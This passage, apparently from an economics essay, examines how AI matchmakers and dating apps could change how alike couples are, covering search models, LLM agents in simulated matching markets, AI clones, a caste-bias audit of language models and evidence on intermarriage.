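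But Adachi assumed that whenever a couple leaves the market, two identical singles replace them. Chade and colleagues report that Lauermann and Nöldeke dropped that assumption in 2014 and found that convergence is guaranteed only if there is exactly one stable matching. Where there are several, as with Dana, Evan, Fay and George, search can approach an unstable result even when search costs are tiny.

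Sorting also depends on the kind of search cost. Suppose a couple of two high types produces 10, a mixed couple 6 and a couple of two low types 3. Becker's condition for efficient sorting holds, since the two sorted couples produce 13 in total and two mixed couples produce 12. If partners split output equally, a high type gets 5 with a high partner and 3 with a low one, while a low type gets 3 or 1.5. Holding out for a high partner therefore gains a high type 2 and a low type 1.5. If each meeting costs a fixed amount, this difference is enough to make high types at least as choosy as low types, which produces sorting.

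If searching takes time, however, each month of waiting delays everything a partner brings. The high type has more to lose from delay, and gains 67% by holding out for a high partner (10 instead of 6), while the low type gains 100% (6 instead of 3). High types may therefore be in more of a hurry and less choosy. Chade and colleagues explain that the complementarity must hold for products as well as sums to rule this out. In this example it fails for products, because 10 × 3 is less than 6 × 6.

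Shimer and Smith (1997), in *Assortative Matching and Search*, added search costs to Becker's model, in which partners can bargain over their shares. In the version published in 2000, they needed still stronger conditions to guarantee sorting. Complementarity had to hold for output and also, in proportional terms, for the extra output a slightly better partner brings and for how fast that extra output rises with one's own rank. So if AI replaces months of waiting with a few paid dates, couples could become more sorted even if the total cost of finding a partner stays the same.

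### When cheaper search mixes people

So far, easier search has mostly made couples more alike, because people wanted either partners similar to themselves or the same partners as everyone else. Idiosyncratic taste has the opposite effect. Suppose that Ann, Beth, Cara and the three men each get 3 points for a partner of the first rank, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. Each also gets 3 extra points with one person whose company they especially enjoy, and these likings are mutual: Ann and Yusuf, Beth and Zack, Cara and Xavier. The table shows the points from each pairing, with the woman's first.

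| | Xavier (1st) | Yusuf (2nd) | Zack (3rd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (1st) | 3, 3 | 5, 6 | 1, 3 |
| Beth (2nd) | 3, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 5 |
| Cara (3rd) | 6, 4 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |

If getting to know someone takes months, they cannot discover these likings in advance, so they choose by rank and the correlation between partners' ranks is 1. A matchmaker that could identify the likings would introduce Ann to Yusuf, Beth to Zack and Cara to Xavier. Everyone would then be with their first choice, and the correlation would be −0.5. In a large population whose tastes were strong and unrelated to rank, the correlation would approach zero. *Unique equilibria and substitution effects in a stochastic model of the marriage market* (2010) models a whole market in which individual taste adds a random element to preferences. People of each type then choose partners of every type, so couples are not strictly sorted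 even when only one trait is recorded.

The likings change the couples only if they are strong enough. If each were worth half a point, Ann would still prefer Xavier. The likings also have to be mutual, as attraction in speed dating often was. The matchmaker has to be able to detect them too, and it is uncertain whether it can.

Wider reach can also lead to more mixed couples. Suppose the town with two equally large religions consists of two neighborhoods, each 90% one religion, and people meet only their neighbors. If b is $100 and each meeting costs $60, someone in the local majority can find a partner of their own religion for about $67, so they hold out for one and all couples share a religion. Then a matchmaker lets everyone meet people from the whole town, still at $60 per meeting. Half of the candidates now belong to the other religion, so holding out costs $120 and people accept whomever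 they meet first. The share of same-religion couples falls from 100% to 50%. If the matchmaker also cuts the cost of a meeting to $40, the share returns to 100%.

An AI matchmaker would probably both widen the range of people each user can meet and make it easier to search among them. Its effect on pairing by a given trait depends on which change is larger relative to how much people care about that trait. Wider reach would probably matter more for occupation, while easier search would probably matter more for religion among the devout.

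### When everyone pursues the rich

In the models so far, people meet candidates at random and decide whom to accept. On a dating site they also decide whom to contact. *Targeted Search in Matching Markets* (Cheremukhin, Restrepo-Echavarria and Tutino, 2016) models that decision. People know what kinds of partners exist but not exactly where to find them. Contacting people at random takes no effort, and the more precisely someone aims at a particular kind of person, the more effort it takes. In the simplest version, two people become a couple only if they aim at each other.

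People choose whom to pursue based on how good a partner someone would be and how likely that person is to be interested. If people prefer partners like themselves, both considerations favor the same people, and couples are alike. If everyone wants a rich partner, the two conflict. When targeting particular people takes a lot of effort, nobody can do it precisely enough for the likelihood of interest to matter much, so everyone tends to pursue the rich. Some poorer people succeed, and mixed-income couples form. Bruch and Newman found similar upward pursuit in messages on a dating site.

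Easier search may undo this. Cheremukhin and colleagues worked out what happens between two groups of equal size as the effort of aiming approaches zero. In all three cases below, everyone prefers a high-ranking partner.

| High type's value from a high or low partner | Low type's value from a high or low partner | Result with almost free search |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or 1 | 1 or 0.8 | Each type pursues its own |
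| 1.5 or 1 | 1 or 0.5 | Low types pursue high types, who divide their attention |
| 1.2 or 1 | 1 or 0.5 | Low types pursue high types, and high types mostly pursue low types |

In the first row, low types lose little by settling for each other, so they stop pursuing people who are pursuing someone else. In the third row, high types gain so little from pairing with another high type that they turn to low types, who are sure to be interested. Which row describes a real population depends on how much people value a better partner, which is hard to infer from marriage rates alone.

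Cheremukhin and colleagues nevertheless estimated such preferences from marriages among Americans aged 21 to 40 in 2012. In their estimates, women mainly pursued men in the top tenth of incomes, while men spread their attention over women in the top four tenths. Their index of preferences is 0 if everyone's ideal partner has the same income and 1 if each income group has a different ideal. Their model gave 0.06, close to a fully shared ranking, while a standard model that leaves out the chance of rejection gave 0.56 from the same marriages. The researchers had no data on who contacted whom, so the choice between the two figures depends entirely on which model is right.

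In *Marrying for money ends up reducing income inequality*, Cheremukhin and Tutino apply the model to data from 2017. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, was 0.35 for married couples' incomes. Random pairing would have given 0.37, and pairing strictly within income groups 0.51. They attribute the low figure to people "reaching up the desirability ladder". A figure below 0.37 would mean that high earners married low earners slightly more often than chance, whereas Hitsch and colleagues found a small positive correlation between spouses' incomes. The figure may also be low because incomes were measured after marriage, when some people may work less because their spouse earns a lot. If Cheremukhin and Tutino are right, though, imprecise search currently holds inequality down, and a matchmaker that made search more precise could raise it.

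### When everyone has an agent

These models include the benefit of easier search to the searcher but not the attention each introduction takes from the person who receives it. An agent that can write to a thousand people with almost no effort has no reason to stop at ten, and if everyone's agent does this, people will receive more messages than they can answer. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask whether this congestion could erase the gains from easier search.

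*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a 2026 simulation of a market in which customers look for contractors, for jobs that range from mounting a television to repairing a historic staircase. Each customer has hidden preferences over six attributes, and a match forms only if it is good enough for both sides. AI improved matches at first, but most of the gains later disappeared. Customers initially got better matches when they described what they wanted in their own words and a language model interpreted the text than when they used a standard form. Most of this benefit came from interpreting the text, and little came from asking follow-up questions.

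Once every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. If contractors had kept answering the same number of requests, the share would have fallen only to about 10%, so the extra requests seem to have reduced the total number of replies too. Prices undid most of the damage, because customers' agents no longer had to contact everyone when they could show how much a job mattered by what they offered to pay.

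The simulation models hired services, not dating, and its exact figures depend on its setup. Dating has the same basic problem, since agents can send more messages without giving people more free evenings. Even in 2003, without any agents, most of men's first emails on the site that Hitsch and colleagues studied got no reply. Few people would want to bid for a date, but a fee for each date, like the $15 that Known charges, or a limit on introductions could have some of the same effect. A matchmaker that proposes one person at a time avoids the flood of messages altogether, because it decides centrally who meets whom.

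*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, June 2026) compares central matching with free negotiation in simulated markets for jobs, high school places and nursery places. Language-model agents represented five participants on each side of a market. In free negotiation, which lasted up to 30 rounds, the researchers either paired the agents at random each round or let the agents on one side choose whom to talk to. In central matching, the agents on one side ranked those on the other, and a fixed procedure such as deferred acceptance determined the pairs. The researchers ran each combination of market, preferences and model 100 times.

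Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of runs for every combination, while negotiation between randomly paired agents never did so in more than 60%. Letting agents choose whom to talk to raised the rate to nearly 100% in a few cases, but most results stayed below 70%. So even with only ten participants, agents that bargain freely may not reach the stable matching that the theory predicts when searching takes very little effort.

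The agents were also more honest than people when honesty was the best strategy. Under deferred acceptance, the side that proposes cannot gain by misreporting its preferences. In comparable markets, the agents reported truthfully 95% of the time on average, against about 55% for human subjects in an earlier experiment. But a procedure once used to assign school places in Boston rewards misreporting because it makes each acceptance final immediately. Under that procedure, many agents misreported and often got a better match as a result. An agent that serves its user faithfully might well misreport its user's preferences if the matching procedure rewards it.

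These conditions were easy in some ways, because each agent had a complete list of its own preferences and could see everyone else's. A dating agent would have to infer what its user wants and guess about the rest. The agents ran on models released in 2025, and newer ones may negotiate better. Under deferred acceptance, the side that proposes gets the best partners that any stable matching allows, and the side that receives the proposals gets the worst. Where more than one stable matching exists, even a central matchmaker that used better models and aimed only to serve its users would have to favor one side or find some compromise between them.

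## How well an AI matchmaker can know its users

In most models of search, people learn how good a partner is as soon as they meet. An AI matchmaker has to estimate this before they meet. It asks users what they want or observes whom they choose, builds a representation of each person, predicts which pairs would like each other, and ranks the candidates. It can make errors at every step. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) describes the same problem for AI agents that shop on behalf of their users. These agents reflect their users' preferences imperfectly, and their combined choices make up market demand.

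Some errors weaken sorting. Suppose a town has two religions of equal size, everyone wants a partner of their own religion, and the matchmaker records the wrong religion for one user in ten at random. If it pairs people whose records match, both records are right in 81% of couples and both are wrong in 1%. The two partners therefore share a religion in 82% of couples, compared with 100% if every record were correct and 50% if people were paired at random.

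Errors in the same direction can strengthen sorting. In one version of the imaginary town, 40 of the 100 couples included someone who insisted on a partner with the same education, and about 70 couples had the same education. If the matchmaker wrongly assumes that everyone insists on this, all 100 couples will. Users are unlikely to notice the mistake, because those who don't care about education have no reason to complain about a partner who shares theirs.

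### Describing what one wants

Dating sites have traditionally used forms to ask about preferences. OkCupid once had users answer 90 to 100 questions, according to *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, and a language model might now learn as much from a short essay.

Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, tested free-text descriptions on 781 people who do paid online tasks such as surveys and puzzles. Each person wrote a paragraph to guide a friend who would pick tasks for them, and then ranked 50 tasks. One wanted tasks under 25 minutes that worked on a phone, and another wanted nothing to do with animals after seeing an upsetting picture. For each task, a language model estimated the probability p at which the person would be indifferent between these two options:

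- getting the task for certain
- a lottery that gives their favorite task with probability p and their least favorite otherwise

If p is 0.7, the task is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

People's rankings were a poor standard for judging the model's scores, because most people sorted their favorites and left the rest roughly where they were. Fully sorting 50 randomly ordered tasks takes at least 39 moves on average, but the final lists were only about 19 moves from the starting order. MBA students did something similar with 31 projects, even though the ranking determined what they would work on for a semester. The model's scores still agreed with the rankings much better than chance, and agreed more closely when people had put more effort into ranking.

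Two days later, 704 of the participants chose between tasks that three methods had assigned to them in simulated markets of 50 people. One method used the model's scores, another used people's own rankings, and the third let each person apply for a single task. When few people wanted the same tasks, about 45% preferred the task from the single application, about 35% the one from the rankings, and only about 20% the one from the model's scores. When many people wanted the same tasks, the model-based tasks did much better, but the ranking-based tasks were still the most popular. Rusak and colleagues conclude that participants preferred the model-based matches in crowded markets, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. The experiment also varied both the allocation method and the source of the preferences, so we can't tell how much the text contributed.

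*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a newer experiment by the same three researchers, in which people ranked between 10 and 100 jobs. As the list grew, their effort leveled off and their choices became less stable. Written descriptions could outperform standard questionnaires when there were many options, since a model can evaluate one more job with very little extra computation. A dating service with thousands of users has the same reason to prefer descriptions.

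But no profile can list how much someone will enjoy an evening with a stranger the way a job advertisement lists the pay and hours. The same essay cites work by Peng Shi, who found that central matching works well when preferences are easy to describe and breaks down when they are idiosyncratic or depend on context. Someone can easily write that they want two children and a Catholic partner, but will find it much harder to describe the kind of conversation they enjoy. A matchmaker that relies on descriptions will therefore learn more about shared rankings and preferences for similarity than about idiosyncratic taste.

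Asking users questions might reveal more. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2025), Li, Tamkin and colleagues developed a method in which the model interviews the user in ordinary language, much as Known does by phone. The system must then turn the answers into scores, which adds more errors. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that different kinds of judgments about the same items conflict when compared on the same monetary scale. A matchmaker with this fault might pick Ann over Beth in a direct comparison but give Beth the higher score. If such inconsistencies are random, they weaken sorting, as the wrongly recorded religions did.

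### What people say and what they choose

Even a perfect record of what users say may not predict whom they will like. *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel) reviews earlier research and reports that a woman who says she prefers extraverted men is no more likely than other women to be attracted to a man who describes himself as extraverted. People who share interests are also no more likely to be attracted to each other when they first meet. In a speed-dating study, Tidwell, Eastwick and Finkel (2013) found that perceived similarity did predict attraction. A matchmaker that tells two people how much they have in common might therefore improve their first date, even if the similarities make little difference.

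These results seem to contradict Hitsch and colleagues, who found that dating site users clearly preferred people of similar age, religion and education when sending first emails. But those users, unlike speed daters, had not yet met the people they were choosing. Many speed-dating studies also recruit from a single university, where participants are about the same age and have similar schooling. What a system can learn from a user's choices therefore depends on when it observes them. A system trained on swipes learns which profiles users choose, and these may differ from the people they like in person.

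Suppose that everyone in the town says education doesn't matter. After a date, though, each person says yes to 80% of partners with the same education and to 40% of the others. Both people therefore say yes after 64% of same-education dates and 16% of mixed ones. If the matchmaker follows what people say and ignores education, half the dates are mixed, and 80% of the resulting couples have the same education. If it follows their choices and always proposes the candidate most likely to lead to a mutual yes, it turns a tendency that users may not know they have into a strict rule. It arranges no mixed dates, so all couples have the same education. People also go on fewer failed dates, because forming a couple takes about 1.6 dates instead of 2.5.

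An individually aligned matchmaker follows the user's own preferences, but it still has to decide which evidence of them to trust. Choices can reveal tastes that people cannot put into words, but they also reflect haste, habit and who happened to be available. In Hitsch and colleagues' simulations, couples were much more alike in education when people's unexplained choices were treated as mistakes than when they were treated as real tastes. How a matchmaker interprets such choices could therefore greatly affect how alike couples are in education.

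A reasonable compromise is to treat users' firm statements as limits and learn from their reactions after dates within those limits. Before using an inferred preference to exclude a whole group, the matchmaker could tell the user what it has noticed, such as that she has said yes to graduates twice as often as to non-graduates, and let her decide whether it should act on that. This won't always work, because someone embarrassed by a racial preference may deny it and then keep turning down matches of the races they disfavor. But asking would stop the matchmaker from enforcing preferences that users, on reflection, do not want to follow.

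### Who is liked and who likes whom

In 2017, Joel and colleagues tested whether a computer could predict attraction between people who had not yet met. They used data from 350 undergraduates who attended speed-dating events in 2005 and 2007. One to two weeks before their event, the students completed a 30-minute questionnaire about their personality, values, well-being and ideal partner, yielding more than 100 measures per person. At the events, each student had about 12 four-minute dates and rated their desire for each partner on a nine-point scale.

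The researchers split each rating into parts:

desire = overall average + how much this person likes people in general + how much people in general like this partner + liking for this particular partner

Suppose the overall average rating is 5. Ana gives her dates an average of 6, so she is 1 point less choosy than average. Ben receives an average of 7, so he is 2 points more popular than average. We would expect Ana to give Ben an 8. If she gives him a 9, the extra point reflects her liking for Ben in particular.

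The researchers then used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines thousands of decision trees and can detect complicated interactions between two people's answers. The table shows how much of the variation in desire came from each part, and how much of each part the questionnaires could predict.

| Part of desire | Share of variation, 2005 | Share of variation, 2007 | How much of it the model predicted |
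|---|---|---|---|
| How much a person likes others in general | 12% | 14% | 4–18% |
| How much others like a person in general | 26% | 23% | 7–27% |
| Liking for a particular person | 35% | 36% | None |
| Measurement error | 27% | 28% | — |

The largest part of the variation in desire was liking for a particular person, and no combination of questionnaire answers predicted that liking. Even at the top of the ranges, the answers predicted less than a tenth of all the variation, and only by predicting who was choosy and who was popular.

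The students in the test were about 19 or 20 years old and attended the same university, so we can learn little from it about whether an atheist would suit a devout Catholic or a 30-year-old a 60-year-old. The researchers also had only questionnaires, with no photos, voice recordings or messages. A few hundred students may be too few for a program to learn subtle combinations of traits, and a modern system could train on far more dates. Still, any company that claims to predict chemistry needs to show that it can do better than the program in this test.

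People learn something about compatibility once they meet. *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* used speed-dating studies from Northwestern University and the University of Toronto. It found that the strongest predictors of later romantic outcomes were a partner's general popularity and a person's particular liking for them. *A Critical Review of the Literature* describes a study in which Eastwick and colleagues followed 208 single people and 1,065 potential partners over seven months. Feelings and beliefs about a specific person explained romantic interest better than the single people's own personalities did.

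Predicting how a relationship will go is harder still. Joel et al. (2020) applied machine learning to 43 datasets on couples. Once the models included a person's own view of the relationship, adding either partner's personality or the other partner's answers did not improve predictions of that person's satisfaction. The models also largely failed to predict whether a relationship would get better or worse.

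Personality could still matter despite the first of these results, because it could shape how people view the relationship. The measures also overlap. Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, found that a single general factor captures most of the variation across 34 common relationship measures. Someone who reports feeling close and committed has more or less reported being satisfied, so personality can add little to the prediction. This overlap doesn't explain the failure to predict change, which is a more serious problem for a matchmaker that promises lasting relationships.

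### Sorting on what the system can predict

A matchmaker that can predict how popular people are, but not who will especially like whom, will sort people by popularity. In the earlier example with Ann, Beth, Cara and three men, a matchmaker that has only their ranks pairs the six people in rank order. This serves each user as well as its information allows, but it also divides them by popularity as much as possible. A matchmaker with better information could have given everyone their first choice.

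Language models may add to this tendency because they are good at guessing common tastes. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The stories concerned things like income, longevity and working conditions rather than partners. But if a user says nothing about a partner's income, a model may default to what most people want. Doing this for everyone would turn separate preferences into a shared ranking.

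Choosing people for their general popularity also can't make everyone better off, because giving one user a more popular partner leaves someone else with a less popular one. But if Ana particularly likes Ben, matching them need not make anyone else worse off. In the 2005 events, liking for a particular person had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the nine-point scale. If this liking is roughly normally distributed, someone who meets five equally popular people and picks a favorite gains about 1.4 points on average, provided the favorite agrees. A matchmaker that took into account how poorly it predicts this liking might therefore propose a varied set of people and let users find out on dates whom they like. This would sort people less by popularity, but it would require more dates than a service that promises one perfect match.

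### AI clones and complicated people

Bumble's founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, has described a future in which users' AIs talk to each other to find compatible pairs, as *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* recounts. Such systems would use AI clones, which are models built from each user's data that meet other users' models on that user's behalf. Clones can meet enormous numbers of other clones, but they are imperfect copies of people. In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) worked out when their errors outweigh the benefit of meeting more candidates.

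In her model, k attributes describe each person, such as style of humor, punctuality and attitude toward authority. The user is at the center of a k-dimensional ball of radius 1, and other people are spread evenly through it. The user wants someone similar, so a shorter distance means a better match. Someone who searches in person meets m people at random, sees their true positions and picks the closest. A platform sees only the clones. If X is a candidate's true position, the clone's position is:

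Y = X + ε

Here ε is random error with variance σ² on every attribute. The user's own clone has errors with the same variance. The platform searches n candidates and picks the one whose clone is closest to the user's.

With one attribute, the closest of m people is on average 1/(m + 1) away. The platform can't get arbitrarily close, because two clones may coincide even when the people differ. If σ is 0.05 on an attribute that runs from −1 to 1, the average distance never falls below about 0.056, however many clones the platform searches. Meeting 17 people in person gives a slightly smaller average distance, but a clone search that does almost as well as 17 dates would still be very useful.

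The picture changes when people have many attributes. The chance that a random person is within half the maximum distance is (1/2)^k, or one in 1,024 for ten attributes and practically zero for 150. Nearly everyone is then almost as far away as possible. The average distance to one random person is k/(k + 1), and meeting a second person and choosing the closer of the two reduces it by:

k / ((2k + 1)(k + 1))

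This gain shrinks as the number of attributes grows, but the platform's advantage over a random introduction shrinks faster, because the errors outweigh the real similarities. Liang proved that with enough attributes, meeting two people in person beats searching an unlimited number of clones. In her simulation with 10,000 clones and σ² = 0.05, two meetings overtook the platform at about 150 attributes.

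The distances in the table come from Liang's formulas. The last column gives the correlation between a clone's reading of an attribute and the person's true value, derived from Liang's assumptions with σ² set to 0.05.

| Number of attributes | Distance after one meeting | Distance to the closer of two people | Clone's accuracy on each attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.866 | 0.79 |
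| 150 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.34 |

With 150 attributes, a second meeting shortens the distance by only about 0.003. Even perfect information about 10,000 people would reduce it only to about 0.94. With that many attributes, nobody in the model can find a partner much like themselves, and two dates help very little.

The clones also get worse as attributes are added. People spread out over more dimensions inside a ball of fixed size, so they differ less on each attribute, while the error on each attribute stays the same. If the error instead shrank with the real differences, so that its variance was always a tenth of theirs, an unlimited clone search would easily beat two meetings, finding someone at a distance of about 0.45 even with very many attributes. The search would need an astronomically large number of candidates, but the theorem's conclusion about unlimited search would no longer hold.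 That conclusion therefore depends on how fast a clone's errors grow with the complexity of the person, which only experiments can settle. Liang notes that better clones keep improving the match, whereas the benefit of a larger pool is limited.

The model also gives every attribute equal weight. Liang points out that clones could work well if only a few attributes matter, or if a few core attributes predict the rest. She thinks Joel's two studies make this unlikely. Those studies show that questionnaires fail to predict compatibility, but questionnaires would also fail if attraction depended on how a particular conversation happened to go. The model also assumes that people judge each other perfectly after one meeting, although more than a quarter of the variation in speed daters' ratings was measurement error.

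Most services use AI only to choose whom a user meets. Liang expects these introductions to be little better than random ones when people have very many attributes. Users probably have a few firm requirements and many minor preferences. A matchmaker could meet the requirements accurately but choose almost at random on the preferences. Couples would then become more alike on requirements such as religion or plans for children, while their similarity on unrelated traits would move closer to what random matching would produce.

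### People with more data

The platform will know some users much better than others, because some have posted online for years and others guard their privacy. Liang extends the model to two equally large groups with identical personalities but clones of different quality. As the pool grows, the chance that a user's best match comes from the group with more data approaches:

f₁ / (f₁ + f₂)

Here f₁ is the probability density of an exact match between the user's clone and the clone of a random candidate with more data, and f₂ is the same density for a candidate with less data. Suppose the error variance is 0.05 for people with more data and 0.10 for people with less. For a user with more data, the formula gives about 50% with one attribute, 70% with ten and 93% with 20. A user with less data gets almost the same result, about 69% with ten attributes.

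Large errors usually push a candidate's clone away from the user's, so candidates with accurate clones are more likely to look like an excellent match. When two candidates' clones look equally close, the one with the more accurate clone is the safer choice, so favoring people with more data benefits the person searching. But it disadvantages people with inaccurate clones, for reasons unrelated to their personalities. Since each person can pair with only one partner, people with more data would tend to pair with each other, and the rest might wait longer or get worse introductions. A standard interview for everyone, like Known's, would narrow this gap but wouldn't remove it if the system understood some accents or ways of speaking less well.

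### Preferences the user never expressed

When users leave something out, a language model may fill the gap with assumptions about people like them. Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Sima Alunty*, tested this with caste, the hereditary system of rank that still shapes marriage in India. They took 100 men's and 100 women's profiles from the matrimonial site Shaadi.com and made 25 versions of each, varying only the caste and income across five castes and five income levels. Five models rated each version from 1 to 10 on social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability, from the point of view of a 25-year-old man or woman of a given caste "who is open to love but comes from a traditional family."

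The models generally rated same-caste matches highest, by up to about 30% on average. Ratings of other matches fell as the distance between the two castes grew, and Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest, received the lowest ratings. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. The caste columns compare a Brahmin candidate with an otherwise identical Dalit when the person looking for a partner was a Brahmin, the highest-ranked of the five castes. The income columns compare the highest income level with the lowest, across people of all castes looking for a partner.

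| Rating | Caste gap, man seeking a wife | Income gap, man seeking a wife | Caste gap, woman seeking a husband | Income gap, woman seeking a husband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptance | 3.3 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Cultural compatibility | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Marital stability | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Caste mattered more than income in every case, although by a much smaller margin for marital stability. The pattern was strongest in Google's Gemini and weakest in Alibaba's Qwen. BharatGPT, a model built for India, also gave Dalits lower ratings. GPT-5-nano and the versions of Qwen and BharatGPT tested are small models. All five models are older than the systems a matchmaker would use in late 2026, so the size of the gaps may have changed.

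One could defend these ratings as accurate. The prompt mentioned a traditional family and asked about social acceptance, and only about 5% of marriages in a 2012 Indian survey were between people of different castes. A user who wants to know how their parents will react is better off with a realistic answer than a polite one.

But predicting a family's reaction is different from knowing what the user wants. The prompt gave the person's caste but didn't say whether caste mattered to them. Roughly a third of the Bengali families that Banerjee and colleagues studied seemed not to care about it. Naik and colleagues caution that the ratings do not represent what members of any caste believe. A matchmaker that used such ratings to choose candidates would impose a stereotype on anyone who disagreed with it. One way to check whether a model is following the user's preferences or a stereotype would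 be to say in the prompt that the user doesn't care about caste, and see whether the gap in cultural compatibility disappears. The audit didn't test this, because it used the same wording throughout.

A matchmaker that overestimates how strongly users prefer their own caste could have a large effect on a population. Suppose there are five castes of equal size, two-thirds of people insist on their own caste, and the remaining third pair with each other without regard to caste. About 73% of couples then share a caste (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/5). If the matchmaker assumes that everyone insists, the figure rises to 100%. A small gap in the ratings could be enough to cause this, because a service that proposes only its highest-rated candidate will choose someone from the user's own caste whether that person leads by three points or a tenth of a point, as long as each caste has a similar candidate.

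## What dating sites and apps did to marriage patterns

Dating sites and apps are the closest thing to a completed test of easier partner search. They let people consider far more candidates than they could meet through friends or work, with less effort per candidate, and many users have since married. In search models, this could either increase or reduce mixing between groups, because wider reach can bring groups together while easier screening can separate them. Several researchers have used marriage records and surveys to test which effect was larger.

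### From questionnaires to swiping

The American survey series How Couples Meet and Stay Together asks people when and how they met their partners. *Disintermediating Your Friends* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2019) uses these surveys to show that by about 2013, meeting online had overtaken meeting through friends as the most common way for heterosexual couples to meet. *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults* (Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong, 2026) adds later survey waves and finds that by 2021, more than 40% of new heterosexual couples had met online, about four times the share in the early 2000s.

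In *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?*, Ershov, Fong and Yildirim (2026) distinguish two generations of online dating technology. Early websites such as Match.com and eHarmony relied on detailed profiles, and eHarmony asked new users 258 questions. Apps such as Tinder, which launched fully in 2013, replaced the questionnaires with photos and showed users people nearby.

Nationally, people's tendency to marry others like themselves changed much less than the way couples met. A Federal Reserve study found little change in this tendency between 2008 and 2021. Online dating could still have affected it, because another trend might have offset the effect or some platforms might have offset others. Researchers have to compare couples or places to separate these possibilities.

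Thomas (2020) took the first approach, using the same surveys as Rosenfeld. According to the summary by Hwang, de Paula and Yang (2026) in *The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages*, Thomas found that online dating contributed to the growth in mixed couples. But people who date online may already have been more open to a partner from another group.

Lee (2016) found that a dating platform in South Korea made couples less alike in occupation and where they lived, but more alike in education and other demographic traits. This fits the search models if users cared more about education than occupation, but goes against Hitsch and colleagues' suggestion that online dating could weaken sorting by education.

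Ortega and Hergovich (2017) simulated a society in which people mostly knew others of their own race. When they added links between strangers to represent online dating, intermarriage rose sharply. Because the simulation only adds acquaintances, it accounts for the wider reach of online dating but not the easier screening, which can separate groups again.

### Eleven platforms and new marriages

Hwang and colleagues compared American states using a large annual census survey. They studied 766,074 people who married between 2008 and 2018, at ages 20 to 50. Nearly 88% had a spouse of the same race, and 44% had one with the same level of education.

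Dating companies don't publish usage by state. The researchers therefore estimated how often people in each state searched Google for the names of eleven platforms, relative to the state's population. They then tested whether same-race marriage was less common than expected in the states and years where a platform was unusually popular. In simplified form, they estimated:

same-race marriage = state + year + other factors + a₁ × Tinder's popularity + a₂ × Match.com's popularity + …

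The state term removes lasting differences between states, such as Massachusetts and Mississippi, and the year term removes changes common to the whole country. The other factors include each person's race, education and year of birth, the mix of singles in the state, and residents' average racial attitudes. Each coefficient, such as a₁, is the change associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the corresponding platform's popularity.

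The table shows the results for seven platforms, in percentage points. An asterisk marks an estimate that is statistically significant at the 10% level.

| Platform | Race filter | Change in same-race marriages | Change in same-education marriages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinder | None | −0.9* | −0.2 |
| eHarmony | Paid version | −0.4* | +0.4 |
| Match.com | Paid version | +0.5* | −0.2 |
| Zoosk | Yes | +0.5* | −0.2 |
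| Hinge | Yes | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| OkCupid | Yes | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Coffee Meets Bagel | Yes | 0.0 | −0.4* |

Tinder had the largest estimated effect. If same-race marriages fall by 0.9 points, mixed marriages rise from about 12.3% to 13.2% of the total, an increase of 7%. Hwang and colleagues point out that 0.9 points is nearly 30% of the three-point fall in same-race marriage over the period. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't mean Tinder caused 30% of the fall, because Tinder's popularity did not necessarily rise by exactly one standard deviation, and the year term removes any effect that was the same in every state.

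Some checks support the finding. Before 2013, same-race marriage followed similar trends in the states where Tinder later became most popular and in other states. The estimate stays at 0.9 points when the researchers use only the years around Tinder's launch. It is larger for people born after 1980 and people with home internet access, who were more likely to use the app.

There are other reasons to be cautious. The Tinder estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level when Tinder is the only platform in the equation, but not when all eleven are included. Five of the 22 estimates in the full analysis were significant at the 10% level, where chance would produce about two. The timing is also a problem. When the researchers compared the quarter of states where Tinder was most popular with the others, the clearest drop came just one year after the launch. Ershov and colleagues cite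 a survey in which the median couple took one to two years to marry, so few of that year's newlyweds can have met on Tinder.

The estimate is also near the upper end of what seems plausible. If one standard deviation of popularity means that 5% of new marriages begin on Tinder, those couples would have to be 18 percentage points less likely to share a race than they would otherwise have been (0.9 ÷ 0.05). At 10%, the gap would have to be nine points, which is more believable. Tinder probably increased intermarriage somewhat, but its true effect may well be smaller than 0.9 points.

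### Who race filters affect

The researchers regard filters as only part of the explanation for the differences between platforms, since platforms also differ in who joins them. Tinder had no race filter, while Match.com and Zoosk had one, which suggests that filters contributed to the difference. But eHarmony also had a race filter, and same-race marriage fell where the site was popular. Coffee Meets Bagel had an education filter and was associated with fewer same-education marriages. The researchers checked the filters in 2022, after the period they studied.

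In early 2022, Hwang and colleagues surveyed 1,986 Black and white Americans aged about 31 to 51 on their use of dating filters. Among those who had dated online, 59% had filtered by age, 47% by distance, 23% by race and 15% by education. People with a stronger preference for a same-race partner were more likely to use the race filter, and Black users were more likely to use it than white users.

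The survey also asked about each person's past marriages, engagements and cohabiting relationships, so the researchers could compare partners the same person had met online with those they had met offline. If someone has always preferred partners of their own race, the preference affects both kinds of relationship and largely cancels out. The comparison used 976 relationships from the 402 people who reported at least two.

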